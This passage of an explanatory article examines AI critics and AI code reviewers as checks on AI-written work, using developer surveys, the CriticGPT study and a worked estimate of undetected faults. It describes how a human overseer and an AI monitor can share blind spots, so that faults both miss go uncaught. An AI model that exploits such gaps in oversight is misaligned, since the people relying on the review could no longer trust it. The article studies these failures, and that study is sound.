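Both sets of answers can be true, because when pull requests are increasing, a tool that saves time on each review may only keep a reviewer from falling further behind. But developers' own estimates of their speed may be unreliable, since those in METR's first trial believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

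The survey also shows how much work AI comments create. These are the shares of developers who met each problem at least half the time:

| Problem with AI review | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| AI comments missed important issues | 54% |
| Comments were too long or complex | 53% |
| Developers worried that their own review was too shallow after relying on AI | 46% |
| Authors didn't respond to AI comments | 45% |
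| Comments were trivial | 42% |
| Comments were inaccurate | 35% |
| Comments were hard or slow to verify | 28% |

Most developers (89%) had checked the validity of AI comments on pull requests they were reviewing. Skipping this check can do harm. One interviewee described pull request authors introducing new problems into the code by acting on comments that looked plausible but made no sense. But 23% of developers had let AI post comments automatically, leaving someone else to check them.

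Developers rated it especially helpful to have the author, an AI or both review a change before a colleague sees it. This can save the colleague from pointing out obvious faults, but it moves some of her work to the author. The developers suggested ways to deal with most problems of AI review, such as telling the AI about a team's rules or having it write shorter comments, but they had no effective remedy for overreliance. At He and colleagues' company, AI reviewers covered more changes while people covered fewer, so a mistake in the AI's review that goes unnoticed at first may never be caught.

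### Faults that the author and the critic both miss

An AI critic is most useful when it notices what the AI author missed. Two models may overlook the same fault because they share training data or lack the same information. In McAleese and colleagues' test, CriticGPT found many faults in ChatGPT's code even though both started from the same trained model, so a shared origin doesn't make a critic useless. But the test can't measure how often both models miss the same fault. Contractors had either planted the bugs or already spotted them, so the test could not include bugs that ChatGPT, CriticGPT and the contractors had all missed.

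Suppose a model's drafts contain 100 faults, of which the critic catches 80, and a person reading without its help would catch half. If the two miss faults independently, the person catches 10 of the critic's 20 misses, and 10 faults go undetected. If the faults the critic misses are also harder for people to find, she might catch only 4, leaving 16 undetected. If she reads only the passages the critic commented on, she may miss all 20. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands suggests that independence is not a safe assumption, because testers were even less likely to refuse the commands the classifier had missed than those it had caught.

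Agreement between checkers can hide the problem. A common way to estimate a total from two independent counts is

estimated faults = found by the critic × found by the person / found by both

If the critic finds 40 faults and the person finds 30, with 24 found by both, the estimated total is 50. Together they have found 46, so about 4 seem to remain. But if the drafts also contain 20 faults that neither can recognise, the counts and the estimate stay the same. Only a checker with different knowledge, or a later failure, would expose those 20.

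Developers in Newman and colleagues' study said one likely source of such faults is that AI often lacks a team's unwritten knowledge, such as why an old part of the program works differently from the rest. This affects both the AI that writes code and the AI that reviews it. Many teams now write this knowledge down. One interviewee wanted authors to use the same instructions for writing code as for reviewing it. That should prevent many faults, but if an instruction is wrong, the reviewing AI will approve code that follows it.

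Running the same critic several times helps less with this problem, and interviewees said multiple passes sometimes found the same issues. The critic needs information that the author didn't have. McAleese and colleagues note that models have corrected their own work more reliably when they had such information. This could be the result of running code on real data or, for the analyst's brief, the current text of the regulations. Someone also has to make sure the critic uses the information. Lijo's AI reviewer could look up the original financial statements, but often didn't when told in its prompt that errors were rare.

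A person can add the most where neither model has the relevant information. For example, the analyst may know from a phone call that the client has stopped importing a product the brief covers. If the brief describes the rules for that product correctly, no critic will flag the section, and she will notice the problem only if she reads beyond the critic's comments.
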